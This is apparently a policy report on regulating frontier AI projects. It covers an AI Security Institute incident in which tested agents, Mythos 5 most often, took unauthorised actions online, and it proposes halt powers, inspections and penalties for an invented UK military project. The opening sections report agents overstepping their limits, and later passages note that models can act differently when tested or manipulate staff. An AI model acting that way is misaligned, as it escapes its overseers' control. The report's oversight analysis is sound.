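| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, because some agents influenced later runs and the test conditions were unusual. Even if the runs had been independent, seeing no incidents in 44 of them would be consistent with a true incident rate of nearly 7%.

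Several of the causes were organisational. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the institute had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

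Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stressed in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that the operation belonged to the institute, not to the companies whose models it was testing. A government body had therefore created the hazard while trying to measure it.

The institute published its account about a week after discovering the problem, far sooner than the British government released the full Windscale report. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it was resuming most of its testing, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, but apparently did not need a regulator's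 permission to restart. Voluntary openness is valuable, but it depends on the judgment of an organisation's current leaders and cannot replace a legal duty.

### A plan for a central US project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether it should. Her report announces four priorities but sets out only three: find out how hard it is to make such systems behave as intended, keep the option of stopping, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists. She then proposes seven safety features:

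| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report dangers quickly, and staff can object anonymously |
| Pause protocols | Junior staff and the president can both stop training |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or reject major steps, using powers from Congress |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
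| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises, such as the theft of a model |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check whether countries obey limits on AI |
| Automated research plan | The Board limits how far AI can speed up or direct AI research |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever *effective compute* grew by a set factor. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in efficiency. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework set this trigger at a doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would produce six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

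The Board would review a safety case at four points: before training begins, after the first and largest stage of training, before staff use the model, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. Moving past each point would require a supermajority vote. In an emergency, a technical worker could ask a designated duty officer to stop a training run immediately. The officer would have no contact with the model, so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from someone more senior.

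Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A single project could at least set one safety standard without falling behind a less careful American company. But a government that had started the project to beat China would still face pressure to weaken the standard, and the plan works only if its leaders accept a long delay.

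The Board could also suffer the vacancies and dismissals that have affected the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing its members in much the same way. Her proposal counts the Board as part of the project's leadership, so the Board would be closer to an in-house regulator with a legal veto than to an external one.

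### How far the nuclear and aviation comparison holds

US nuclear rules, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes them, require a reactor design to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable measure. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several safety practices, and that risks now appear during development, before release. An AI regulator will therefore have to rely more on limiting what a model can access, and less on calculating how likely it is to fail.

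AI also changes much faster than naval reactors, which can serve for 30 years or more. A frontier model loses much of its value within months as newer ones appear, so a regulator that took two years to approve one would be approving an obsolete model. Faster approval is not enough, because a decision can become unsafe as models improve, as the AI Security Institute's old decision on internet access did. Permission should expire after a fixed time, or sooner if the model gains an important new capability or new access.

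A third difference is that AI models can be copied. An air force knows where its aircraft are and can ground them, but a government may not notice the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but a data centre's calculations leave no physical trace that shows whether they were permitted. Khanna is right that a government cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded. That objection to regulation is weaker for a secret government model, provided that the government prevents its theft.

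Copying also has advantages for safety. The AI Security Institute could run one dangerous exercise 122 times, whereas nobody could repeatedly crash Nimrod aircraft to find a faulty pipe. An operator can also correct every copy it controls at nearly the same time.

The organisational lessons from nuclear power and aviation apply to AI better than the technical ones. Managers can ignore a warning, treat past success as proof of safety or investigate their own mistakes whether they run a reactor or a data centre. Experience from those industries is therefore useful for deciding who should have a veto, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an AI system will fail.

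### An invented project: finding the law

Suppose Britain's Ministry of Defence starts Project Heron to train a frontier model that finds software weaknesses and helps plan cyber operations. The ministry owns the data centre, and a contractor trains and runs the model. Together they spend £2 million a day on computing and staff.

Existing law covers little of Heron's main risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act would let courts fine the contractor but not the ministry, and it is poorly suited to a case where the model breaks into a bank without physically hurting anyone. The EU AI Act does not bind a British military project, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence.

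The best choice is a new Act that expressly binds the Crown and makes it unlawful to train or run a frontier model without permission. Parliament should set the duties and powers and let the regulator update the technical thresholds. The ministry could build the data centre while Parliament debated the bill, but not begin training. If the bill passed six months after the data centre was ready, the delay could cost up to £365 million.

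### Placing Heron's regulator

The Defence Safety Authority already has inspectors with security clearance, but it has no statutory powers. The AI Security Institute has more of the necessary expertise, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), and it runs dangerous tests that also need a regulator.

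A separate statutory regulator would be safer. It could report to the Department for Work and Pensions, which already oversees the Office for Nuclear Regulation and has no stake in Heron. The institute could supply test results, while the regulator would make the decisions and inspect the institute.

The main problem is staffing. Few people understand frontier AI, and the institute already pays less than private companies. A new regulator might take some of the institute's best people, or have to hire from Heron's contractor. Ministers at the Department for Work and Pensions would also know little about AI, so the regulator would need direct access to Parliament.

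### Deciding who can halt Heron

Heron should let many people stop work briefly and only a few stop it for long:

| Who | What they can halt | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical worker | One training run or agent | One hour |
| Duty safety officer | All training and agents | One day |
| Project director or defence secretary | The whole project | As long as they choose |
| Regulator | Training, use or copying | Until it is satisfied |

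A worker needs much less evidence to justify a short halt than the regulator needs to justify a long one. A halt is worth its cost when pH > C, where p is the chance that it prevents an accident, H is the harm the accident would cause and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose that an accident would cause £10 billion of damage and that stopping costs about £83,000 an hour. A one-hour halt is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 120,000 chance of preventing the accident. The chance must exceed 1 in 5,000 for a one-day halt and about 1 in 170 for a 30-day halt. Nobody will know these probabilities accurately, and the calculation leaves out any advantage that a rival gains from the halt.

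Heron would also need the regulator's permission at each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints. Only the prime minister should be able to overrule a refusal, and should have to do so in writing and inform a parliamentary committee with security clearance. This keeps the final decision on national security with an elected leader, but a determined prime minister could still take the risk.

Stopping a model in use can be harder than stopping its training. If Heron defends military networks, switching it off could leave them exposed. The ministry should therefore prove before deployment that it can manage without Heron for at least a week, which means paying for older tools and keeping people trained to use them. It also needs a register of where every copy is running so that it can carry out an order to stop.

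### What Heron's inspectors may see

Inspectors should be able to question staff, run their own tests, and read training records, safety reports and logs of what the model did in real operations. The logs matter because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Inspectors also need to check that the model they tested is the one in use, which they can do by comparing the *cryptographic hashes* of the two models' files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.

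Inspectors can test the model inside Heron's data centre instead of taking the weights away. This reduces the risk of theft but makes inspectors depend on equipment the operator controls. The regulator should install its own monitoring there, with an alarm for unexpected internet traffic, because the AI Security Institute's general monitoring took three days to reveal the institute's own incident.

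This access means more people know what Heron can do, and vetting them takes time. Before signing contracts, the ministry would also need consent from allies and the contractor to show their information to inspectors.

### Choosing a penalty for Heron

Fining the ministry would mostly move public money from one part of the government to another. Even private developers may escape punishment. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's own testing failures, Schneier linked the company's power to the fact that no one there was arrested for illegal hacking.

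The strongest penalty for the ministry would be losing permission to start the next training stage until it had fixed the problem. The contractor's strongest penalty would be losing its fee, with a ban on claiming the money back from the government. Deliberately misleading the regulator should be a crime. A named official should approve each safety case, because Rocky Flats showed how difficult it is to prosecute individuals when responsibility is spread across an institution.

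Each penalty has a drawback. A stopped project still costs £2 million a day, and a contractor that might lose its fee will ask for a higher one. Officials who fear prosecution may hide mistakes, so the law should protect anyone who promptly reports an honest error.

### What the public learns about Heron

The regulator should publish its rules and the numbers of permissions granted, permissions refused, serious incidents, and overdue repairs. It should keep secret the software weaknesses Heron has found and any details that would help someone steal or misuse the model. An adversary could infer from even limited figures that Heron was in trouble, so the regulator might have to delay publishing some of them, but a cleared parliamentary committee should receive them immediately.

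Anyone the model harms or targets needs to know much sooner. The AI Security Institute contacted GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, before publishing its report. Heron's managers might hesitate to do the same because a warning could reveal a secret operation. The regulator should therefore have the power to send a warning through the National Cyber Security Centre that describes the attack and how to stop it but does not name Heron. Some recipients would guess where it came from, but they could still protect themselves.
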